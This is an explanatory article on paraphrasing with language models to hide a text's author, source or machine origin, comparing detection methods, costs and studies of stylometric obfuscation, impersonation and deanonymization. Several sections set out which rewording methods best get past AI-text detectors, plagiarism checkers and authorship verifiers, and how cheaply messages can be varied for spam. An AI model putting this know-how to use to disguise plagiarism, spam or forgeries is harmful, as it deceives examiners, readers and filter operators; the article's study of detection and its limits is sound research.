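# Paraphrasing with language models to hide where a text came from: identity concealment, plagiarism and spam, compared with translation, hand editing and other cheap methods

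## What ties a text to its source

Paraphrasing to conceal provenance means rewording a text so that readers, or the software they rely on, can no longer tell where it came from. People did this by hand long before computers. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue or rewrite it, now do it in seconds for almost nothing. Students use them to disguise copied essays, spammers use them to send a thousand versions of one message, and some people use them to hide their own style when they publish anonymously. People also use them to reword model-written text so that it passes for human work, a use that did not exist before the models.

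Provenance means where a text came from: its author, its sources, its sender, and whether a machine wrote it. Knowing one of these does not establish the others. A student may hand in an essay that she typed herself but copied word for word from somebody else's article. A campaign may pay a person to write one letter and then post it under three hundred names.

### Four questions and the usual tests

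The oldest question about a text's source is who wrote it, and the usual test is stylometry, the measurement of writing habits to identify or compare authors. An analyst measures habits that writers give little thought to, such as how often they use "upon", where they put commas and how long their sentences run. Analysts mostly leave out nouns and verbs, which depend more on the topic than on the writer. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used word counts to settle who wrote twelve disputed Federalist Papers. Authorship attribution means picking the most likely author from a set of candidates, while authorship verification means deciding whether one named person wrote a given text. Language models have recently made it possible to use subject matter as evidence along with habit. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026),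 Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, one at a time and with no list of candidates, and it named the right reviewer for 55% of them.

The usual test for copying is text matching. A plagiarism checker breaks a document into short overlapping strings of text and looks them up in a collection of web pages, articles and earlier student papers. Storing every string would take too much room, so Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, describe a way to store only a selection, known as fingerprints, and still find small partial copies. They point out that quotation and revision also create copies. Turnitin, whose checker many universities use, likewise warns customers that its percentage is a similarity score, which rises even when a student quotes a source properly.

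Spam filters and platform moderators try to detect when many messages come from one sender. Without needing a library of sources, a filter compares incoming messages with each other and groups the near-identical ones, since hundreds of strangers are unlikely to write the same forty words independently. Account records and posting times provide further evidence that doesn't depend on wording.

The newest question about a text's source is whether a machine wrote it. An AI-text detector scores how likely this is, usually based on how predictable the wording is. A language model mostly picks words to which it assigns high probability, so another model tends to assign high probability to its text too, while people more often choose less likely words. A model's provider can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the word choices that a checker can detect later.

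Whether a machine wrote a text can mean two things. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separate content origin (whose ideas, facts and structure these are) from linguistic surface (who or what chose the final wording). An article that a journalist drafts and a model polishes has human content and a machine surface. Desai and colleagues similarly separate ideas from prose. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, instead use degrees of AI involvement, with surface polishing at one end and changes to discourse structure further along.

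### What a paraphrase changes

Linguists have never agreed on one definition of paraphrase, and *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) collects several competing ones. A strict definition requires identical meaning. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) requires only approximately the same meaning in different words, so it accepts a bus that "seats" 40 students and one that "crams in" 40 as a pair, although "crams in" implies overcrowding. It sorts such changes into 25 kinds and checks the list against samples from two collections of paraphrases. Swapping synonyms and varying function words (small grammatical words such as "of" and "the") made up 74% of the changes in one collection and 49% in the other. Function words are also what stylometry relies on most. The list even treats "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" as a paraphrase of "Google bought YouTube", although the first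 describes a negotiation and the second a completed purchase.

A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep the meaning, even if it doesn't fully succeed. The paraphraser is the model or tool that does the rewording, which is a language model unless otherwise stated.

Here is an invented paragraph from a local newsletter:

> The town of Harlow Bridge closed its public swimming pool in March 2019 because repairs to the roof would have cost £410,000. Attendance had been falling for years, mind you, and by the end barely sixty people a day came through the doors. The council said it would reopen the pool if a private operator came forward. None did. In 2022 it sold the site to a housing association, which built thirty-two flats there.

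And here is an invented paraphrase, of the kind a language model produces:

> Harlow Bridge closed its public swimming pool in March 2019, faced with a £410,000 bill for roof repairs. Visitor numbers had been falling for a long time, and fewer than sixty people came each day by the time it closed. Officials offered to reopen the pool under a private operator, but no company volunteered, so in 2022 the council sold the land to a housing association, which built thirty-two flats on it.

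Only 34 of the 89 different words in the two versions appear in both, mostly names, figures, function words and nouns that are hard to avoid (roof, council, flats). In the first sentence, the cost now comes before the closure. Five sentences averaging 15 words have become three averaging 24. The paraphrase also drops "mind you" and the two-word sentence, which are the sort of habits a stylometrist would use to identify the writer.

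If punctuation and capitals are ignored, a passage of *n* words contains *n* − 4 overlapping five-word strings, so the 74-word original has 70 and the 73-word paraphrase has 69. They share three, all from the phrase "its public swimming pool in March 2019". A text matcher would therefore find only a pool and a date in common, which any account of the closure would contain.

The facts fare much better. Both versions report that:

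- Harlow Bridge closed its public pool in March 2019;
- the reason was a £410,000 roof repair;
- attendance had been falling for a long time;
- it stood at about sixty people a day by the end;
- the council was willing to reopen the pool under a private operator;
- no operator came forward;
- the council sold the site to a housing association in 2022;
- the association built thirty-two flats there.

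The attendance figure has changed slightly, because "barely sixty" means only just sixty and "fewer than sixty" means some smaller number. The other facts are intact, and the account still runs in the same order, from the closure to the flats. Anyone who had read the newsletter would recognise the story.

Models reword real texts in a similar way. Perrone and Romano had four small open models reword 1,800 human-written texts (news, fiction and web pages) with instructions to keep the meaning and roughly the length, but the results came out at 0.80 of the original length. Vocabulary overlap, the number of words found in both versions divided by the number found in either, averaged 0.46. The swimming-pool pair scores 0.38, so it is reworded somewhat more heavily. Edit distance, where 0 means identical texts, was 0.60. Similarity of meaning, where 1 is the maximum, stayed at 0.89.

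### False alarms, detections and AUROC

Each of these tests can produce a score, and somebody has to choose a cut-off above which a text gets flagged. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent texts that end up above the cut-off. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the texts sought that do. Lowering the cut-off can only raise them. The AUROC leaves the cut-off out of it: it is the chance that a test scores a random target text above a random innocent one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", the curve being a plot of TPR against FPR at every possible cut-off.)

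Suppose a detector gives scores from 0 to 100 to 100 essays by people and 100 by a model, with these invented results:

| Score | Human essays | Machine essays |
|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 0 | 15 |
| 85–94 | 5 | 0 |
| 55–84 | 0 | 85 |
| 0–54 | 95 | 0 |

The AUROC is the share of machine-human essay pairs in which the machine essay scores higher, and here there are 10,000 pairs. The top 15 machine essays outscore all 100 human essays, which accounts for 1,500 pairs. The other 85 each outscore 95 human essays, which adds 8,075. The total is 9,575 of 10,000 pairs, an AUROC of 0.96, and by that measure the detector looks excellent.

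At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the detector may wrongly flag one person in a hundred. The cut-off then has to be above four of the five human essays in the 85–94 band, so the detector misses the 85 machine essays that score lower and catches only 15 out of 100. A cut-off of 55 would catch all 100, but it would also flag five people who wrote their own essays. The AUROC averages the detection rate over all possible false positive rates. Rates from 0 to 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a detector can do badly there with little effect on its AUROC.

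Real detectors can have a high AUROC and still miss most machine texts at a low false positive rate (FPR). Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, report a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine texts at 1% FPR on one task. Perrone and Romano tested FastDetectGPT, which scores how predictable a text is. On text straight from a model, it had an AUROC of 0.99 and a TPR of 91% at 1% FPR. On human texts that a model had reworded, the AUROC fell to 0.87 and the TPR to 31%. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the detector is meant to identify the source of the content, which was human, or of the wording.

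Average accuracy can also hide a useful test. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) describes two hypothetical detectors. Detector A identifies 1% of machine texts perfectly and guesses at random on the rest, while detector B is right 50.5% of the time on everything. Their average accuracy is the same, but only A could ever give grounds for an accusation.

Even an FPR of 1% is a loose standard when most people are innocent. If a model wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the invented detector would flag 15 of the model's essays and 9 honest ones, so more than a third of the accused students would be innocent. The best current systems do far better on easy material. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 human documents in English, about 0.01%, and still caught 97% of the texts whose ideas and wording both came from a model. In a smaller sample,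 it detected the model's involvement in 79% of texts where a person had supplied the ideas and a model the prose, though that group includes some very light edits.

False accusations happen. The writer who went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of AI use in May 2026, and the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked the chatbot Claude whether AI had been used. The author was later cleared of misconduct.

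### When rewording is misuse

None of these tests measures wrongdoing. Rewording is misuse when it deceives a person or organization about where a text came from and they are entitled to rely on that information. Examples are a reader, an examiner or the company that runs a spam filter.

A paraphrase that cites its source does not hide it. A student who rewords the Harlow Bridge newsletter and credits it has replaced nearly all of its five-word strings, but her teacher still knows where the story came from. Deleting the credit would mislead the teacher about the source, although a text matcher would still find only three shared strings. A properly cited block quotation raises the similarity score without misleading anyone.

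A hired copy editor may rewrite half the sentences in a memoir while only the author's name goes on the cover. This generally doesn't mislead readers, because they take the name to mean that the life and the claims are the author's, not that the author wrote every clause. The same editing would be misuse in an essay for a language examination, because the examiner is marking the prose. Both judgments stay the same if a language model does the editing, unless a rule treats human and machine help differently.

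Rules on AI-generated text disagree about how much help from a model is too much. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) separate a text's genesis, the factual record of which words came from a person and which from a model, from the norm that sorts acceptable use from unacceptable. One common kind of norm sets a threshold, τ, and counts a document as AI-generated if the share of its tokens (words or pieces of words) that came from a model is at least τ. An essay of 400 tokens, 100 of them from a model, has a share of 0.25, so it counts as AI-generated at τ = 0.2 and human at τ = 0.5. They found that researchers who build test collections for detectors often leave the threshold unstated, even though AI-use policies commonly allow some co-writing.

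The entitlement clause also keeps anonymity from counting as misuse by default. A nurse who uses a model to make her style less recognizable in an unsigned letter reporting her hospital has hidden her identity from an employer with no claim to it. A restaurant owner who posts ten reworded reviews of his own kitchen, however, misleads readers, who are entitled to think that ten customers ate there. The definition can't settle disagreements about the entitlement itself, such as whether readers of a literary magazine may assume that a person wrote the stories when the magazine doesn't say who or what wrote them.

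## What it costs to reword a text

Disguising a text takes money or time, and some skill. Somebody then has to compare the new version with the original to check whether the meaning is the same, and the prose may be worse. A careful person would also count the penalty for getting caught, multiplied by its probability. The methods differ mostly in which of these burdens they reduce.

### Doing it by hand or hiring someone

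A student who rewords a copied essay herself pays nobody and mainly spends time. Professional editors' speeds give only a rough idea of how much, because someone disguising a text can settle for worse prose than an editor but has to change more of it. Editors Canada's *What editors charge* repeats a rule of thumb from a standard copyediting handbook: two to three pages an hour for a stylistic edit of an ordinary text, and one to two for a difficult one. At the usual 250 words to a page, 1,000 words take between an hour and twenty minutes and four hours. Editors who only correct grammar and consistency go faster, and Belcher's *How to Hire & Work With an Academic Copyeditor* puts their average at about 1,000 words an hour.

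Someone who rewords an essay by hand, sentence by sentence, reads all of it and will usually notice if a claim has changed, so the result needs less checking afterward.

Hiring an editor costs tens of dollars or pounds per 1,000 words. The Editorial Freelancers Association's *2026 Rate Chart* (2026), based on a survey of over 1,100 members of the American association, gives median rates of 3.5 to 5 cents a word, or $35 to $50 per 1,000 words, for line editing nonfiction, which means working through the style sentence by sentence. *Suggested minimum rates* (2026), from CIEP, the main British editors' institute, start at £42.66 an hour for rewriting, or £57 to £85 for 1,000 words of ordinary text at the handbook's pace.

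A ghostwriter costs several times as much, since the work includes composing the text. The Editorial Freelancers Association puts articles and essays at 15 to 30 cents a word, or $150 to $300 for 1,000 words, which take its members roughly one to three hours to write. Students who buy coursework offer far less, an average of $33.32 per 1,000 words in a 2019 analysis of 1,579 Twitter messages described in Times Higher Education's *Contract cheating requests 'blatant and wide-ranging'*. Paper mills, which sell finished research papers to academics who want their names on them, charge almost $800 for a typical ghostwritten paper and up to $5,000 for lead authorship, according to Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article? $800, according to paper mills* (2026), which reports on a study of more than 18,000 advertisements.

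Students could get coursework written quickly well before chatbots. *Turnaround time and market capacity in contract cheating* (2014) found that students asked for university assignments to be finished within five days on average, and that for every contractor who got a job, about ten others had offered to finish it in time.

Someone who buys an essay from a ghostwriter needs no writing skill, and if the essay is original, a plagiarism checker has no source to find. But the ghostwriter knows who bought it. In Orlando Advocate's *Contract-Cheating Companies Tempt Time-Strapped Students*, the researcher Thomas Lancaster describes British students who paid for essays and then faced blackmail. In one Western Australian study, only 10% of the students who had bought work said they knew of that risk. Quality is also uncertain, since most essay mills do not guarantee a passing grade.

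### Synonym software and round-trip translation

Long before chatbots, people used programs that replace words with entries from a thesaurus. These run almost instantly, cost little or nothing and require no skill. But a program that ignores context picks the wrong sense of a word, so the user must either correct the text by hand or leave in odd phrases that suggest software was used.

Later methods of replacing words with synonyms choose the replacements more carefully, but they still damage the prose. *TH-Bench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of altering machine-written text to get it past AI-text detectors. It measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. On a set of essays, replacing selected words with synonyms raised the average perplexity from 16.8 to 62.5, while a chat model that rewrote the whole text left it at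 16.6. Perplexity is a crude measure of quality, because good human prose raises it too. Still, such a large increase after a few word swaps probably means that many of the new words fit badly.

Round-trip translation means translating a text into another language and back. At the Editorial Freelancers Association's rates, human translation out of English costs 12 to 19 cents a word and translation into English costs 6 to 18, so the round trip would cost $180 to $370 for 1,000 words, more than a ghostwriter charges. Free translation websites made the method practical. The user doesn't need to know the other language, since only the final English version matters, but the second translation can get wrong any detail that the first one dropped. Finnish, for instance, has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a sentence about a surgeon and her patient can come back with a male surgeon.

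### What a model charges

Providers charge software developers by the token. Puter's *Claude API Pricing* puts one token at about 0.75 English words, so a text of 1,000 words is about 1,300 tokens, and a paraphrase of the same length is another 1,300. The charge, in the formula that OpenAI publishes, is the number of tokens in each direction, divided by a million and multiplied by the rate. (A further term covers stored input that the customer uses again, which is zero here.)

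According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens as of December 2026. So:

- input: 1,300 ÷ 1,000,000 × $8 = $0.0104
- output: 1,300 ÷ 1,000,000 × $40 = $0.0520
- total: $0.0624

Rewording 1,000 words with one of the strongest models on sale therefore costs about six cents, about five of them for the output. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same two rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and rates a quarter as high for GPT-6.2 Sol. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, which brings the same job to less than a tenth of a cent. The actual charge is somewhat higher because the instructions also count as input. If a model reasons at length before it answers, providers bill that reasoning as output, which can multiply the price several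 times. Many people pay nothing, since the free version of a chatbot will reword an essay.

The table scales the job up to 10,000 messages of 1,000 words each, which is ten million words.

| Who or what does the work | 1,000 words | 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0008 | $7.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.016 | $156 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.062 | $624 |
| Line editor | $35–$50 | $350,000–$500,000 |
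| Ghostwriter | $150–$300 | $1.5–$3 million |

An editor working at two to three pages an hour would need 13,000 to 20,000 hours to edit ten million words. Editors Canada says an experienced freelancer bills 20 to 25 hours a week, so even at 25 hours the job would take one person ten to fifteen years. Sham reviews and spam are usually much shorter than the texts assumed here. For the same number of 100-word messages, every figure drops to a tenth, and the ratio between the editor's figures and the model's stays the same.

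That gap overstates what a spammer saves, because spammers didn't pay editors to reword each message. They sent the same message 10,000 times or filled in a template with interchangeable phrases, and both methods were already nearly free. A model's advantage for them is that it can word each message differently throughout, for a few hundred dollars at most.

### What a humanizer subscription adds

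Students, including honest ones whose work is sometimes flagged by detectors, often pay $10 to $20 a month for premium humanizers that scan and rewrite their essays, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*. A student who pays $10 and hands in five essays that month spends $2 on each. The same $10 would buy 160 rewrites of 1,000 words from Claude Fable 5.2, at six cents each.

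The subscriber is therefore mostly paying for things like convenience and reassurance rather than the rewording. The reassurance comes from a detector included in some of these products, which lets students see a score before the teacher does. How useful that score is depends on whether the teacher's detector gives a similar one.

Rewording also does not hide how a document was written. Many teachers now check a file's version history, where 1,000 words appearing all at once suggest pasting. The Star reports that some companies sell software to fake the typing as well. Like the humanizer, this software takes little effort to use, but the student has to pay for it, and another company then knows what the student did.

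### Why some methods take 25 times as long as others

The price of a chatbot doesn't show how much computing it uses. Zheng and colleagues ran each method on their own server and recorded the time and graphics memory it used. They tested the methods on academic texts of 100 to 1,000 tokens written by five models in three fields, with up to ten texts of each length per model and field.

The time a rewrite took depended on how many steps the method needed. Asking a model to rewrite the whole text took about 23 seconds on average, and building each sentence from the output of several models at once took about 26. Replacing words one at a time took about 573 seconds, because the method had to generate and test candidates for each word before moving on. That was about 25 times as long as rewriting the whole text, yet it changed far less of the text and did little to fool detectors. Running a dedicated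 paraphrasing model five times in a row took about five times as long as running it once.

Memory use hardly varied with the length of the text. Every method needed about 40 gigabytes or more, and the one that kept several models loaded needed 80, much more than an ordinary home computer's graphics card has. The rewriting and word replacement methods used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, on research code that nobody had tuned to save memory, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to a commercial service in late 2026. The ratios between methods are more useful because they depend mainly on the number of steps.

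More computing time did not reliably produce a better disguise or a better text. Essays' similarity in meaning to the originals fell from 0.87 after one pass of the paraphrasing model to 0.52 after five, by which point much of the content was gone. Replacing a larger share of the words made the text harder to detect, but it also took longer and did more damage. No method tested was best on evasion, quality and computation together.

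### Fluency, variety and other languages

Before chatbots, disguising a text so that it still read well required someone who could write. The British institute's rates, for example, are for an editor with training and some experience. A chatbot produces fluent prose in seconds for people who could not write it themselves.

A language model can also reword the same complaint forty times for a few cents each, and the last version takes the user no more effort than the first. A person hired to do this gets bored and starts repeating phrases, and charges as much for the fortieth version as for the first. But a model has favourite phrasings too, so its versions may resemble each other more than letters from forty people would.

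Translation used to be a separate expense. A translator working from English charges $120 to $190 for 1,000 words at the Editorial Freelancers Association's rates and translates one or two pages an hour. A model can reword a message and translate it into Portuguese in one pass for roughly the price of paraphrasing it in English, though some languages need more tokens for the same content. A person who reads only English can therefore send 1,000 different messages in Portuguese.

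### Errors of meaning

That sender cannot tell whether the messages are right. Checking has fallen least in price, and it is now the largest cost for anyone who cares about accuracy. The closest service editors sell is proofreading, which the Editorial Freelancers Association's chart lists at 2 to 3 cents a word for nonfiction. At that rate, proofreading 1,000 words costs $20 to $30, more than 300 times the price of rewording them with the flagship model. Proofreading the 10,000 messages would cost $200,000 or more.

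Spammers can skip checking a paraphrase for errors, since a wrong detail in one message out of 10,000 does them almost no harm, but other people can't. Suppose a nurse reports her hospital in an unsigned letter. She writes that "at least three" patients got the wrong drug, and the paraphrase says "three". If the hospital finds a fourth, her account looks careless, and she can't easily come forward to correct it.

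Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for reading. The paraphrases that Perrone and Romano tested scored high, but a sentence that has lost the word "not" can score just as well, because nearly all its other words match the original. A second model can compare the two versions for a few more cents and will catch many errors, but somebody who knows the subject still has to decide which differences matter. A student who has reworded an article without understanding it will struggle to do that.

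### Records and the price of getting caught

Paraphrasing with a chatbot creates a record that hand editing does not. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, although eligible business customers can arrange for it to store nothing. During those 30 days, the company may hold the original text, the paraphrase and details of the account used, which together are far better evidence of origin than any comparison of style. Teachers have no access to these records, so they matter little in a dispute over an essay, but they matter much more in a criminal case, where a court may order a provider to hand them over. Someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no copy with a provider, but needs enough memory and technical knowledge, and files may remain on the computer.

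The chance of getting caught is the hardest part of the cost to estimate. The Star reports that many institutions have seen a sharp rise in misconduct cases, much of it related to AI. That doesn't show that the risk to each student has risen, because many more students are using the tools. But even a small risk can outweigh all the other costs. If a student would pay $5,000 to avoid failing a course, and the chance of being caught and failed is one in a hundred, the expected penalty is $50, or about 800 times the six cents she might have spent on the paraphrase. Cheaper models wouldn't reduce that $50, which would fall only if the paraphrase made detection less likely or the university made the penalty lighter.

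## Hiding who wrote a text

Whether paraphrasing a text makes its writer harder to identify depends on which features of the text the searcher measures. Most of the evidence comes from stylometry, where different methods count different writing habits.

### How analysts recognize a writer

The oldest approach counts common words. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, gave their most accurate program 557 measurements of each text. Of these, 403 were the frequencies of individual function words, and the rest covered features including letters, common letter pairs, parts of speech and punctuation. The program learned to tell the candidates apart from about 6,500 words by each, mostly school essays and work reports, then assigned a new text to the candidate who fitted best. Another of their programs scored writers' choices among synonyms. "Verdant" has many synonyms,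 so a match on it counts for more than a match on a word with few.

Other methods compare short runs of characters. The newsletter writer's "mind you," is nine characters long, counting the space and the comma, and an analyst who finds it in several of his texts has found both a set phrase and a punctuation habit.

Newer methods use a neural network to pick out writing habits. The network turns each text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Its developers train it on texts by many people, until texts by the same person get similar vectors and texts by different people get dissimilar ones. The analyst then measures how close two texts' vectors are. It is hard to tell which habits produced a match, which makes the result awkward for an expert witness to explain.

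A court also needs more than the name of the best-fitting candidate, because the real writer may not be among the candidates. Forensic analysts therefore use a likelihood ratio:

> likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the suspect wrote the text ÷ probability of the evidence if somebody else did

A ratio of 200 means the resemblance is 200 times as likely if the suspect wrote the text as if someone else did, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not write it. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe a method called LambdaG that estimates such a ratio from grammar alone. It replaces content words with labels, so that "the council sold the site" becomes something like "the NOUN VERB the NOUN". It then estimates how likely each word or label is to follow the ones before it, both in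 the suspect's known writing and in the writing of a reference group. The ratio compares the probability of the disputed text under these two sets of estimates. Other methods produce only a similarity score, which analysts convert into a ratio using the scores of text pairs whose authors they know.

To find the probability that the suspect wrote the text, the analyst multiplies the odds before the comparison by the ratio, then converts the result to a probability. Brennan and colleagues imagine Alice, who publishes an anonymous letter about abuses at a company with about 100 employees, and her boss Bob, who compares it with his employees' writing. If Bob has no other evidence, the odds on Alice start at 1 to 99. A ratio of 200 would raise them to 200 to 99, a probability of about 67%. If Alice had reworded the letter and the ratio had dropped to 2, the odds would be 2 to 99, a probability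 of about 2%.

### Hiding a style and imitating one

Alice only wants to keep Bob from identifying her as the author, so she succeeds if he names someone else or no one. Forging a message is much harder because the forger has to make Bob name one particular wrong person.

Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie on a trip around the world and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell the two apart because his semicolons had a different grammatical function. But a failed imitation may still hide the forger, since a text that doesn't read like the victim's doesn't necessarily read like the forger's.

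### Disguise by hand and by translation

Brennan and colleagues recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The task took about an hour and paid three dollars, plus two more for following the quality guidelines. Of 100 submissions, 45 met the requirements. Each participant handed in older writing and wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighborhood for a college application and tried to hide their style, with no advice on how. In the other, they described their day in the manner of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of *The Road*.

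On the disguised passages, the programs did little or no better than guessing. Imitating McCarthy hid the writers about as well, and the programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, depending on the program. The program with 557 measurements made that mistake about half as often as the others. Participants had mostly shortened their sentences and chosen simpler words, and several said they had tried to "dumb down" their writing.

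Round-trip translation did worse in a separate test on 12 volunteers. Translating a text into German or Japanese and back generally cut the accuracy of two programs from about 65% to about 50%, and the accuracy of the synonym program from about 85% to 75%. It also damaged the text. After translation through both German and Japanese, McCarthy's line about how "the things you put into your head are there forever" began "You are dead, that there always is set".

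The experiment had no control group, so the fall to chance level is weaker evidence than it first seemed that amateurs could defeat stylometry in an hour. The disguised passages were also on a different topic from the older writing, and the programs might have done badly on neighborhood descriptions even if the writers hadn't been hiding anything.

*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) describes a rerun that fixed this. The researchers recruited new writers in 2019 and gave them all the neighborhood task. They randomly assigned 27 to hide their style, 17 to imitate McCarthy and 21 to write with no instructions about style. With ten candidates, where random guessing is right 10% of the time, the program named the right writer for about 40% of the undisguised essays and 20% of the disguised ones. On the original participants' older writing, the same kind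 of program had been right 83% of the time with 45 candidates. Much of the drop in accuracy in the original study therefore probably came from the change of topic, and disguise then halved the remaining accuracy. The groups were small, and hiding one's style worked better than imitation, the reverse of the original result, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

The researchers also put the 21 undisguised essays through Google Translate, which had moved to neural networks since the first study. Translation now lowered accuracy by roughly as much as imitating McCarthy did, and it rarely changed the meaning drastically. But it could leave misspellings in place, and a habitual misspelling can give a writer away. One participant's "optomistic" was unchanged after translation into German and back.

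### Paraphrasing with a model

Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, trained a separate verifier for each of 25 people who had written reviews on Yelp or the film site IMDb, or had kept a blog. They then had GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 paraphrase texts not used in training. They scored the verifiers by F1, which is 1 when a verifier identifies all of a person's texts and no one else's, and falls with either kind of error. The strongest type of verifier averaged 0.94 on the original texts, 0.63 on GPT-4's paraphrases and 0.50 on Llama 3.1's.

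The averages hide large differences between writers. After GPT-4's paraphrasing, the score for one film reviewer fell from 0.99 to 0.01, while another's stayed at 0.98. A writer who can't run the verifier herself can't tell which of these she resembles. Shokri and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by aiming the rewording at each writer's most distinctive habit, which they could identify only because they had the verifiers. With GPT-4, this lowered scores from a simpler type of verifier by a further 0.02 on Yelp, 0.07 on film reviews and 0.13 on blogs. With Llama, it made the film reviews slightly easier to attribute.

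The study did not check how well the paraphrases kept the meaning, so Llama may have hidden writers better only because it changed their meaning more. The verifiers were also trained only on unaltered texts. An analyst who suspected paraphrasing might recover some of the lost accuracy by training a verifier on paraphrases as well.

*Occluded Oculus* (Dilworth, 2026), a much smaller comparison, found that round-trip translation disguised the author least, paraphrasing did better, and imitation by a language model did best. Software choosing among three candidates still named the right author in all three cases. The evidence for the ranking is weak because the test used a single essay. The software also had the unaltered essay among its samples of the author's work, so the test mostly measured how far each version had moved from the original.

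Some people reword texts to protect the writers. Universities hold large collections of students' forum posts that would be useful for research, but ethics boards often forbid releasing them even with the names removed. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite posts from three collections in the style of groups of students who write alike. The aim was for each post to keep its content and still read like a student's, but not like the original writer's.

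Three attribution programs then ranked all the students by how likely they were to have written a rewritten post. A program scored 1 if the true author came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and Li and colleagues divided the average by the score of a random ranking. Rewriting lowered this ratio for every program on every collection, most of all for the strongest program. Tools trained on the rewritten posts to sort them by qualities such as confusion or subject did almost as well as tools trained on the originals.

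On the posts from a large public university, plainer methods, including an ordinary paraphrase, hid the students better than the style-preserving method did. But they lost the students' style, in one case by capitalizing and formalizing a casual post. When 24 college and graduate students compared rewrites of the same post, they judged the style-preserving version closer to the original writer about two thirds of the time. Alice can give up her style to stay anonymous, but a researcher who studies how students write needs their styles intact. Li and colleagues give no formal guarantee of privacy, and their method doesn't remove names or other personal details, so a university would have to do that separately.

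### Imitating a particular person

Zeng and Nini tested whether a chatbot could do what Starbuck had tried to do. Their collections covered 182 people: 76 employees of Enron, whose emails became public after the company collapsed, 46 people who had donated or produced chats and text messages, and 60 British Twitter users. Half of the Twitter users served only as training data, so fewer than 182 people were imitated. OpenAI's GPT-4o received samples of each target's writing and a text by somebody else, which it rewrote in the target's style. Six verification methods, including LambdaG and three neural networks, then compared the result with the target's real writing.

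The great majority of the likelihood ratios pointed to a different writer. AdHominem, one of the neural networks, mostly gave ratios close to 1, which are inconclusive. The results varied little across four ways of instructing GPT-4o, from a single sentence to several rounds of planning and selection. They were most decisive for tweets and least decisive for emails.

Some methods even rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. On the Enron emails, one neural network's rejection rate was 69% higher, in relative terms, for GPT-4o's imitations than for other people's real emails. Looking for a reason, Zeng and Nini found that the imitations used a wider range of words than the targets did and repeated themselves less. They suggest that the neural networks may partly be detecting machine writing. If so, the networks would probably also reject an email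 that the target wrote and then had a chatbot polish, which would be a serious problem in court.

These results don't tell Alice much, because Zeng and Nini tested only whether a text could pass as the target's, not whether anyone could trace it to the person whose text GPT-4o had rewritten. They didn't test human readers either, such as a mother judging whether an email is from her daughter. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and a newer model might do better. So might a forger who revised the text after checking it with a verifier.

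### Traces of the disguise

An analyst can sometimes tell that somebody has disguised a text without being able to identify them. In 2020 Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan showed that they could often detect texts altered by the automatic obfuscation programs of the time, because these made the prose less smooth. Other researchers had already managed to guess which languages a round-trip translation had passed through.

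The perplexity scores in Zheng and colleagues' comparison suggest that language models have removed most of the roughness from paraphrased text. But Shokri and colleagues cite earlier research in which models imposed a distinctive style on whatever they paraphrased, and Perrone and Romano found that AI-text detectors still catch some human texts that models have reworded.

Clumsy prose used to be the sign that a writer had disguised a text. Now the sign is prose that reads like a language model's, which is weaker evidence because many people with nothing to hide have a chatbot polish their writing. Such signs matter little to someone sending an unsigned letter, which already shows that its writer wants to stay hidden. They matter more to a forger, because any sign of a machine may prompt a closer examination that would expose the forgery.

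### What the text says about its writer

A faithful paraphrase also keeps details that can identify Alice. Her letter describes harassment, unpaid overtime and stolen designs so specifically that Bob concludes it came from inside the company. If the letter describes something that happened at a meeting of four employees, and Bob assumes that one of them wrote it, the odds on Alice start at 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 99. Even the weak likelihood ratio of 2 that remains after her rewording raises them to 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%.

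Language models can now do this sort of detective work on thousands of people at once. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied people who had linked their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles, which let the researchers check the model's answers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers. In one test, they gave a model with web access a description of each of 338 people, based on their posts. The model named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, and in nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

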